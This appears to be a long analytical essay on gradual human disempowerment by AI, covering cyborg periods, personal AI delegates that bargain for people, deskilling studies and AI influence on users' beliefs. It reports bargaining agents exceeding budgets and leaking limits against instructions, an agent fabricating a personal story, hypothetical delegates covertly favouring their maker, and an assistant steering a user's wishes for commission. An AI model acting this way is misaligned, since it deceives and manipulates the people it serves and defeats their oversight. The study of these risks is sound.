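Chess is the usual example of how partnerships between people and AI begin and end. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both men using computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Many people took this as evidence that a person who knows how to work with a machine will always add something.

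*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post based mainly on the ideas of Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, treats the stage when human-AI teams do best as temporary. It divides the history of a field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of the two outperform either alone. In the AI period, people's contribution is "negligible to negative". The post placed chess and Go in the AI period, programming and visual art in the cyborg period, and research on making AI safe in the human period. Some fields may never reach the AI period, according to the post, and others may skip the cyborg period.

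Readers of the post disputed the chess example. One argued that a player with an engine can't be worse than the engine, because the player can always make the move it suggests. That is true, but to add anything the player has to know when to choose a different move. The same reader also found claims that human-engine teams still beat engines, though the evidence included a 2016 interview, and another commenter doubted that the published ratings allowed a fair comparison. Nobody produced a clear recent test. Top-level games mostly end in draws, which would make a small human contribution hard to detect.

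A comment under the post proposes a better test than asking who wins: how best to divide $1,000 for a project between human labour and AI. A field is in the AI period when spending it all on AI gives a better result than any other split. People can complement an AI and still fail this test. A grandmaster might improve an engine's play slightly, but if the same money spent on computing power would improve it more, a team that wanted to win would buy the computing power.

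The post concludes from this that people should act soon, because those who work in teams with AI have more power to influence events than people had before, and once AI is clearly stronger it may be too late to change course. The order in which AI changes different fields therefore matters. If AI starts to help people coordinate before it speeds up AI research, they have a better chance of agreeing on limits. On this view, as for Licklider, symbiosis is a period to use well. The evidence from medicine suggests that it may already be ending in some tasks.

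### Keeping people who add no accuracy

People might stay valuable even when they make results slightly less accurate, because some questions have no right answer until somebody decides what they want. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one is expressing a preference, not making a prediction that an AI could make better. According to the comment that proposed the $1,000 test, people's preferences and feedback would remain very valuable even in the AI period, though it leaves open how to classify a field where people provide nothing else. This argument supports a lasting role for the patient, but offers less support for the role of the doctor who checks the diagnosis.

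People can also keep their jobs because others trust them or prefer them to AI. Crowds still watch human chess champions who would lose to a chess program on a phone, because they want to see people play. Some patients may want to hear a diagnosis from a person. These preferences could fade as people get used to AI. The need for physical work is a more solid reason to employ people, as long as robots can't turn a patient over or hold a scalpel. But a nurse who carries out an AI's instructions all day has little influence over the treatment, even though she has kept her job.

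Liability works differently because the law can bind every competitor at once. If all hospitals must have a doctor approve each diagnosis, none gains an advantage by dropping the doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing teams with unaided people makes sense where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* goes further and argues that the relevant question for medicine is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. But if researchers made only that comparison, nobody would notice if the required doctor were making the AI's diagnoses worse. The doctor might then be there mainly to take the blame, like the people in Elish's crumple zone.

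The best reason to accept a small loss of accuracy is that some errors do more harm than others. At 95 per cent accuracy, the imaginary reviewer adds 85 errors in every 10,000 cases. If one case in 10,000 contains a disastrous AI error and she catches 40 per cent of those too, she prevents 0.4 disasters. Leaving her wages aside, she is worth keeping if a disaster does more harm than about 213 ordinary errors. A disaster on an electricity grid would easily do that much harm, but a mistake in sorting customers' emails rarely would.

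This calculation assumes that she never causes a disaster by overruling a system that was right, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. It also assumes that she is good at recognising disasters, which is hard to check because they are rare. Shi and colleagues have some evidence on a related skill. Their groups of three correctly judged 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans they saw without AI help, but only 81.2 and 84.9 per cent with the two kinds of help. An organisation that keeps people mainly to prevent disasters may therefore do better to have them judge each case before they see the AI's assessment.

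## Whether personal AI delegates would preserve people's influence

People who can no longer improve an AI's work could still have an AI delegate, an agent that pursues one person's interests by acting, bargaining or voting on their behalf. If everyone had a capable delegate, people's influence would no longer depend on how fast they can think or act. Kulveit and colleagues include delegates among their remedies for gradual disempowerment, and want them to advocate for people "with high fidelity" while keeping up with the competition that pushes people out. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, a later post by one of the same authors, repeats the recommendation but denies that delegates are "The Solution".

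Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* presents the most ambitious version of the idea. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. Usually it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose one rule on everybody. Krier expects AI agents to remove most of that cost. The delegate of a family whose child has asthma could charge delivery trucks for using their street, and each truck's agent would pay or take another route. The delegates of 10,000 residents could agree on a joint price for a factory's extra emissions almost instantly, perhaps before any of the residents had heard of the factory's plan. In a programme thesis for the British research agency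 ARIA, Obadia (2026) similarly envisions agents as people's "faithful representatives".

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, are more worried about whom the agents will work for. They distinguish platform agents, which internet companies control and design to serve their own interests, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. They expect agents to be platform agents by default, because the big companies already have the users and the data, and have spent billions on AI that they need to earn back.

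### A delegate negotiates a lease

Suppose a nurse tells her delegate to find her a quiet flat near the hospital for at most $1,600 a month. She doesn't mention that her father may move in next year, because it doesn't occur to her that this matters.

The delegate has to interpret what she wrote. "Quiet" might mean far from traffic, or it might mean thick walls for someone who sleeps during the day. When her instruction doesn't settle the question, the delegate relies on what it knows about her and on defaults that its maker chose. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded employees' belongings after interviewing each owner for less than ten minutes. One agent judged its owner's taste very well but missed the fact that he already had a snowboard identical to the one it bought him.

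Next, the delegate bargains with the landlord's agent. If the landlord would accept $1,300, any rent between that and $1,600 is better for both sides than no deal. Let $\beta$ be the share of the $300 gap that goes to the landlord. The rent is then

$$1300 + 300\beta,$$

and equally strong agents might settle at $1,450. The nurse's delegate can do worse by revealing her limit, or by accepting the first offer below it. It might also concede a ban on extra occupants in return for a lower rent, since it has never heard of her father.

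The delegate then reports that it has found her a flat for $1,520, $80 under her limit. This is true and sounds like a success, but the useful comparison is with the $1,450 that a better bargainer would have got. The lease is thirty pages long, and any summary short enough to save her time leaves out nearly all of it, possibly including the clause about occupants.

If she finds the clause later, she can correct the delegate's model of her preferences, but the lease still binds her for a year. If she never finds it and gives the delegate a good rating, she teaches it that she likes such deals. She could insist on approving every lease before the delegate signs, but other tenants' delegates sign within seconds, so she may lose the flat while she is on a ward. Delegates were supposed to keep human speed from limiting her influence, and requiring her approval brings that limit back.

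### Experiments with bargaining agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate the prices of real electronic goods, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its budget. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, played both sides. Sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average, and 14 per cent less in the worst case, when a weaker model sold for them. Buyers paid about 2 per cent more when a weaker model bought for them. These averages come from 39 negotiations with a mean price of about $1.4 million, so expensive houses dominate them.

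The choice of seller's agent affected the average discount far more than the choice of buyer's agent. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If rents work the same way, the nurse's rent will depend more on her landlord's agent than on her own.

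Some agents also disobeyed their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its buyer's budget about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent or less for the strongest models. Buyers' agents often revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and some then paid more than the list price. Agents with generous budgets haggled less, so people with more to spend got smaller discounts. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But within one family of models, Zhu and colleagues found that the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers, which suggests that a gap between cheap and expensive delegates could persist as both improve.

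In the Anthropic trial in December 2025, AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees, who each got $100 to spend. The agents traded in four parallel versions of a marketplace without checking back with the employees, and only one version counted. In that version, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

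Employees hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale with 4 as perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results after seeing both sets, and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The nurse would have even less to go on, because she sees only one lease. But few people care much about $3 on a second-hand book, and someone overpaying by hundreds of dollars a year has more reason to look closely. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company whose models they were rating.

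Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to sales or prices. So in this trial, the model people happened to get affected the outcome more than their instructions did. One agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, also made up a story about having just moved house. If an agent made up something similar about a tenant's circumstances, it could give her landlord grounds to end the lease.

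### Loyalty that the user can check

A delegate can preserve a person's influence only if it is loyal and the person can tell whether it is. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved". The hardest case is hidden misalignment. For example, a delegate could slightly favour landlords who use its maker's software, and each lease it produced would still look reasonable on its own.

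Krier relies on competition to deal with this. He expects users to identify disloyal agents quickly and abandon them. The Anthropic trial is evidence against the first half of that, at least for small differences in quality, since people with the worse agent were about as satisfied. Checking more deals helps only slowly. Suppose a delegate settles hundreds of small matters a week, such as road fees and electricity prices, and betrays its user in a fraction $b$ of them. If she recognises a betrayal with probability $r$ when she looks at it, her chance of catching at least one in $k$ random checks is

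$$1-(1-br)^k.$$

With $b$ at 1 per cent and perfect recognition, she needs 69 checks to have an even chance of catching a betrayal. If she recognises only one betrayal in five, because the deals are too complex for her to judge, she needs about 350.

She doesn't have to do this alone. Thousands of tenants would use the same few models, so a consumer group could test every delegate on the market with the same imaginary tenant and compare the leases. Kapoor and colleagues also propose clearinghouses, independent servers that would handle agents' transactions, monitor them for collusion and fraud, and offer redress. These checks would catch a delegate that treats tenants badly in general, but they wouldn't help with the clause affecting the nurse's father, because whether it was a mistake depends on facts about her.

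A delegate's loyalty can also become unclear without any deception. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers a customer a lower premium if she lets her delegate discourage her from buying sugary food. She may be glad to accept, but her delegate then applies the insurer's policy to her. After fifty such agreements, she might struggle to tell whose reasons it is following when it suggests what to eat.

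### Stronger agents for richer people

Richer people may have stronger delegates. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and proposes "agent vouchers", public money that would guarantee everyone a basic delegate, much as public defenders guarantee everyone a lawyer. But a bargaining agent, unlike a phone, is less useful when the other side has a better one. Vouchers would guarantee a minimum but still let richer people buy stronger agents.

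Large organisations would have more reason to buy better agents even if tenants and landlords were equally rich. Suppose a better agent costs $50,000 a year and adds $10 a month to each rent it negotiates. A company with 5,000 flats would gain $600,000 a year in rent, while a tenant who paid the same price for an agent could save $120 a year. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their delegates to deal only with equally capable agents, but a tenant who needs a flat by Friday may not be able to refuse the landlord's agent.

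Equally strong delegates wouldn't produce equal bargains either. If the nurse is about to lose her current home, she might pay up to $1,900. Agents that split the difference would then settle at $1,600, which is $150 more than before, even though her delegate is just as loyal and skilful. Krier recognises this problem in his example of a poor farmer who needs cash and so sells a factory the right to pollute at a low price. Krier leaves it to democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights.

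Loyal delegates can also work against each other. If ten of them bid for one flat, they push the rent towards the most that the second-keenest tenant would pay, and the landlord gets most of the gain. Krier responds that delegates could form coalitions, which people now rarely do because organising is so much work. But landlords' agents could form coalitions just as fast. He also concedes that no outside party enforces a contract with the state, so a government could make a bargain with its citizens' delegates and later break it. He proposes public records of agreements and automated audits of officials as safeguards, but these still depend on somebody being able to make the government obey.

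### Leaving a delegate

The nurse is better protected against a bad delegate if she can replace it, but advocates of delegates disagree about how easy that would be. Krier assumes that the cost of switching will approach zero. Kapoor and colleagues expect a general-purpose agent to be harder to leave than today's websites, because it will have spent years learning about its user. A new delegate would have to start again from something like her one-line request for a quiet flat. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also treats as crucial whether agents work within one platform or across several.

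Kapoor and colleagues want governments to explore laws requiring suppliers to hand over a user's data when she leaves. They think users also need open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a company that begins by serving users may later stop, but it can't alter a copy that somebody else is running. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, would rather require AI developers to give other firms deep access to their models, so that those firms can adapt them to different users. This avoids the security risks of releasing a powerful model to everyone. The nurse could then choose who trained her delegate's loyalties, but the delegate would still run on a model that one company owned, and she would depend on regulators to keep the access open.

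### Interests served without participation

A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* separates the doubt that everyone would get a loyal AI from the doubt that loyal AIs would be enough to preserve people's influence. The second doubt would apply to a nurse whose AI delegate has chosen her homes, invested her savings and cast her votes, always as she would have wanted. At sixty she lives well, but she can't explain her investments or name a law she voted for.

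*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is little to regret in this. It describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says that well-aligned AI could increase their effective control over events and that refusing to hand decisions over might be a grave mistake. The post compares letting people make decisions in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This comparison fits poorly with the post's claim about control, because a child has very little power even when a good guardian serves the child's interests. The nurse is better off than the child if she can give her delegate new instructions or dismiss it, as a client can with a lawyer, and if she understands enough to know when she should.

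Whether a person who lets an AI delegate handle her money and her vote is disempowered depends on the definition. Under Kulveit and colleagues' general definition, she is not disempowered as long as a change in her wishes would still change what happens to her money and her vote. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge, because her share of influence has shrunk only if the delegate's actions on her behalf don't count as her own influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe elections that continue while politicians ask AI what to do, which suggests that they would consider her relatively disempowered. She also meets part of their description of absolute disempowerment, because she can't understand the rules she lives under without AI, although she lacks nothing she needs.

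She is mostly not disempowered under Bales's categories. She has a good life, so she isn't incapacitated, and humanity isn't disenfranchised as long as delegates represent people's values in public decisions. Whether she is dominated depends on the company that supplies her delegate. If the company could change the delegate's loyalties whenever it liked, it would have power over her even if it never used that power. Sienicki and Sienicki would ask whether she and everyone else could realistically take the decisions back. A right to dismiss their delegates would not be enough if nobody remembered how to do the delegates' work.

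A delegate also needs to know what its user wants, and people learn much of what they want by making choices. The nurse may have learned that she cares about daylight by renting a dark flat. Krier wants a delegate's aims to change as its user's do, but someone who hasn't chosen a home in thirty years has had fewer chances to learn what she likes. A delegate could give her some of those chances by showing her three different flats and asking her to choose. She would have to want that, however, and *The Coasean Singularity?* expects people to weigh the quality of a decision against the effort they save by delegating it.

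## The argument that reliance on AI erodes skill and judgement

A person can dismiss a bad AI delegate, or reject a bad schedule for the electricity grid, only if she can tell that it is bad. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people will lose abilities like this one by using AI sensibly. The argument goes round in a circle:

1. People hand over decisions that AI makes better than they do.
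2. They then get less practice, and their own skill declines.
3. With less skill, they are less able to judge what the AI produces or to refuse it.
4. So they hand over more.

Krook bases the circle on the Theory of Technology Dominance. In that theory, firms adopt a technology because it is efficient, workers lose the skills it replaces, and the loss makes them rely on it more. He leaves the third step mostly implicit, but without it the process would not be circular.

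This argument does not depend on AI being hostile. Krook imagines an AI that acts in everybody's best interests, and compares humanity's future to the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and daily schedule for 13 years. The comparison fits only in part, because Spears kept touring and choreographing dances throughout, so she was able to run her life but had no legal right to. People who had let their skills decline would still have that right, but a court could not restore their ability to use it.

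Krook's evidence for the second step is too weak to support the argument. He cites a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 319 knowledge workers reported that, when they used generative AI, they put in less mental effort, did less of the work themselves and did more checking. He infers a "direct atrophy" of skills such as recall and synthesis, but the survey didn't test anyone's skills. He also cites a study of jobs and wages in over 160 countries, which found that craft jobs in manufacturing had declined, but a decline in jobs doesn't show that craftsmen became less skilled.

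### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

"Deskilling" can mean losing a skill, never acquiring it, or not using it. One engineer wrote grid schedules ten years ago but no longer could. Her younger colleague has only ever approved an AI's drafts. A third engineer could find the mistake in today's draft but doesn't look. All three would approve the same bad schedule, but the first needs a refresher course, the second years of training, and the third a reason to pay attention.

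The third engineer's problem is often automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite other evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants. People answered questions designed to test whether they stop to reflect, and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the experimenters varied. Good advice raised their scores, while faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. The participants it misled still had the ability to reason but didn't use it.

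Automation bias is not universal. The doctors in the kidney trial made the opposite mistake and rejected much of GPT-5's good advice.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after using AI comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent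 of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign clinics to get the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients, and the seasons as possible factors. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Workload is another possible cause. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with AI, so the endoscopists may have been more hurried or tired in the second period.

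The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in clinics where they had started higher, and took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors are affected. But a rate that starts high partly by luck will tend to fall even if the doctors' skill hasn't changed.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the Polish endoscopists may have kept their skill and failed to use it because they had become less watchful. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the second period, so it seems unlikely that they forgot how to spot a growth within three months. The researchers themselves spoke of "a genuine change in behavior". This explanation would also be bad news for anyone who hopes to preserve skill through regular practice, since working without AI almost half the time did not prevent the fall.

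A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
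|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before, but the experienced group's results are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The phases also came in a fixed order, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of time. This matters most for the beginners, who were improving anyway. Three beginners did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

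Both studies may be right. In Norway, the endoscopists lost the AI permanently, knew they would have to work without it, and had time to regain old habits. In Poland, endoscopists had the AI on some days and not on others. The AI also gave the experienced endoscopists in Norway no measurable benefit, so they may never have relied on it.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a chat assistant that was able to write the whole solution. They were assigned to the two groups at random, which allows a firmer conclusion about cause. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or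 about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper and Anthropic's summary of it both give the gap as 17 per cent. That group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Half of the programmers with AI met no more than one error during the tasks, while the median without AI was three, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors. This supports the third step of Krook's circle, because programmers need debugging skills when an AI's code goes wrong. The workers in the Microsoft survey were doing more checking, but people may not become good at checking work they have never struggled to do.

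Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers let it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes, took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Seven others, who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, roughly the average without AI. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

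The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the programmers would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. It also can't show that anyone lost a skill, since none of the programmers had the skill to begin with. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further, because users of an agent don't even have to work out what to ask.

Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, examined competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI help, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the ICPC, a student contest held without AI, those whose records shifted further towards these signs did better. Yao doesn't conclude that AI made them better. The qualifying rounds may have removed those who let AI solve practice problems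 for them and kept those who used it to learn. The signs are also ambiguous, because a programmer who is improving without AI will also get more solutions right first time.

In a survey by Gerlich, frequent users of AI did worse at critical thinking, but people were surveyed only once, so weaker thinkers may just use AI more. Freire and colleagues discuss the survey in a September 2026 review. They call it "an open empirical question" whether reduced practice leads to durable skill loss, and for which people and tasks. The review is mainly about why people treat AI as human and doesn't cover the deskilling evidence systematically, but the conflicting colonoscopy results support their caution.

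### Whether the circle feeds itself

Even if each step of Krook's circle is true, the process might stop early. Suppose that whenever a worker delegates another 10 per cent of her work, she loses 5 points of skill, and that losing 5 points leads her to delegate a further 3 per cent. Each round is then 0.3 times the size of the last. If she begins by delegating 20 per cent, she ends up at

$$\frac{20}{1-0.3} \approx 29 \text{ per cent.}$$

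She relies on AI more than she intended, but she still does most of her own work. If losing 5 points instead led her to delegate another 12 per cent, each round would be larger than the one before, and she would eventually delegate all her work.

The argument depends on how strongly lost skill leads to more delegation, and none of these studies measured that. The Polish endoscopists couldn't delegate more when their detection rate fell, because whether they had AI depended on the date. Shen and Tamkin's programmers went through the cycle only once. The pilot studies for that experiment do offer a hint, since about 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI in one pilot used it anyway, as did about a quarter in another with stricter warnings. These were paid online workers who, like many employees, had a reason to finish quickly.

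Improvements in AI would also give people more reason to delegate even if their own skills stayed the same. Deskilling then matters less because it causes delegation than because it makes delegation harder to reverse.

### From one person's skill to everyone's control

The obvious reply to Krook is that people have lost skills to technology before and still gained power from it. Writing reduced the need to memorise, and calculators reduced the need for long division. Most people today are worse at both than a trained clerk of 1800, but they can keep better records and solve harder problems.

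The reply works for these cases because people don't need the lost skill to control the tool. An accountant who can't do long division can still tell that a total is far too large, and a second calculator will give the same answer. One of the students Krook quotes can no longer spell without autocorrect, but she can still see whether a message means what she intended. Satellite navigation is a harder case. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who followed audiovisual guidance did worse at orientation and recognising their route than drivers with paper maps. The guided drivers reached their destinations, but they would have been less able to notice a wrong turn or find their way if the device failed.

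Skill loss threatens control most clearly when people need the skill to supervise the AI or to manage without it. Scheduling the electricity grid is a skill people need for both purposes. Engineers who can't write a schedule will struggle to find a flaw in one, and they can't credibly threaten to switch the AI off. Unlike a calculator, an AI can also plan and evaluate, so people who rely on it may lose the ability to check the work as well as do it.

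Society doesn't need everyone to keep such skills. Most people have never known how to run a power grid. How many people must keep a skill depends on how much warning they would get of a failure and how many systems could fail together. In aviation, every crew must be able to fly the aircraft because a failing autopilot gives no warning and no expert can board in time. Airline pilots must therefore have made recent take-offs and landings and pass regular simulator checks, which include emergencies flown by hand. Even these requirements are not always enough. The qualified crew of Air France Flight 447 lost control of the aircraft after its autopilot disconnected.

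Suppose a country has 40 regional power grids, each of which needs 12 engineers to run it by hand. If the AI fails in one region at a time, a single reserve team of 12 could cover the whole country. If all 40 regions use the same model and a flaw forces them to switch it off on the same day, the country needs 480 engineers. Widespread use of a few models therefore increases the number of people who have to keep the skill, while removing the everyday reason to keep it.

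The number could also fall without anybody getting worse at their job. If careers last 40 years, ages are evenly spread and newcomers stop learning to schedule by hand, after 20 years only the engineers in the second half of their careers, half of the total, will have the skill. After 40 years nobody will have it or be able to teach it. The result with programmers may therefore matter more for society than the result with endoscopists, because failure to learn affects every new generation.

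Krook's claim is broader, since he expects people to lose critical thinking and decision-making in general. A reserve team of twelve engineers can run a grid for a million people who don't understand it, but no such team could make up for this loss, because a few careful voters can't exercise judgement for a million who have stopped. The evidence for this claim is also the weakest, consisting mainly of surveys and short experiments.

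### Ways to keep the skill

Practising a task without AI can cause harm when the AI does it better. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. A rule that made people drive regularly to stay in practice would hurt some of them. The same applies to colonoscopy, where Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Pilots avoid most of this harm by rehearsing emergencies in simulators. Grid engineers could similarly use past data to schedule a previous day by hand and compare their schedule with the AI's.

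AI might also teach people the skills it would otherwise replace. The seven programmers who asked only about concepts show that someone can use an assistant and still learn, though they learned only about as much as people without one. However, ordinary use of a helpful system does not necessarily teach. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the Norwegian beginners to remain better at detection after the AI had shown them where to look. Their detection rate rose while they used the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained once they stopped using it.

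An interface can also require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as in the kidney trial and one arm of the trial with 70 American physicians. The kidney doctors almost never gave up a correct first answer after bad advice, which suggests that committing first protects against automation bias. However, they also kept many wrong first answers. Neither trial tested whether doctors who work this way for a year keep more of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues want future studies to examine such "cognitive forcing techniques" as a remedy for deskilling.

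Requiring workers to give a first answer takes time, and those in a hurry can type anything to get past the screen. Tests without AI are harder to evade. Two programmers can hand in identical work when only one understands it, and Yao's contest results suggest that an examination without AI may show which one does. An employer could hold such an examination every year for the staff who supervise its AI systems, as airlines do for pilots. Airlines do this because regulators require all of them to. A grid operator that tested and retrained its engineers voluntarily would bear the cost every year and see the benefit only if it ever had to switch the AI off.

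## The argument that integrated AI changes what people want and believe

A person can keep all her skills and still lose control if constant contact with an AI changes what she wants or believes. The argument has three steps:

1. A person is in control when outcomes follow her own aims.
2. An AI that she consults all day can change those aims, along with the beliefs she relies on to pursue them.
3. So she can get everything she asks for and still have lost control.

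The assistant that talked its user into whichever holiday paid more commission is an example of AI changing what a person wants. It scored perfectly on a measure that compared her wishes with her bookings, because it had changed her wishes too. But this amounts to a loss of control only if her new aims are no longer really hers, since good teachers also change what their students want without taking control of them.

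### When a changed mind is still one's own

Autonomy means governing one's own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites Prunkl's distinction between two parts of it, authenticity and agency. Authenticity is pursuing goals that are truly one's own, and agency is the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world. An AI could increase a person's agency while reducing her authenticity, by helping her get more of what someone else has taught her to want.

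One way to test whether a new desire or belief is "truly one's own" is to ask whether the person would endorse the change if she learned how it came about. This is more workable than requiring freedom from outside influence, because everybody learns their tastes and morals partly from others. Suppose a woman gives up her plan to become a teacher after months of discussing it with her AI assistant. She would probably stand by her decision if the assistant's questions had led her to notice that she dislikes classrooms, but probably not if its maker earned a fee for every user who enrolled in a business course instead.

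The test can fail because a deep enough influence also changes how she judges influences. A member of a cult may learn exactly how the cult recruited her and approve. It helps to ask her after some time away and to have somebody else explain what happened. Requiring her consent in advance would be too strict, because people are sometimes glad to have heard an argument they had tried to avoid.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

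Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. Or it might press her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might be short of time and let it draft a public comment that misstates her view.

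The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for their potential for disempowerment, from "none" to "severe". The ratings describe potential because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. In a severe case, an AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might say she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's published summary.

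| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

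A few conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most of these users continued to hold those beliefs. The study found signs of harm to beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to actions in 0.018 per cent. It found none for value judgements, though people whose values have shifted may not notice or mention it.

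In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where users appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed high where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A user's approval is therefore poor evidence that she would pass the endorsement test, because she hasn't yet learned how her belief came about. Training models on such ratings could also reward disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers during training, and found that selecting its highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

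This evidence only partly supports the second step of the argument. Anthropic stresses that users mostly asked for these verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance, so people were giving up judgement more than Claude was taking it. The researchers also studied each conversation in isolation, so a user whose aims had shifted over a hundred conversations might appear in the last one to know exactly what she wanted. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

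### How assistants respond when people hand over decisions

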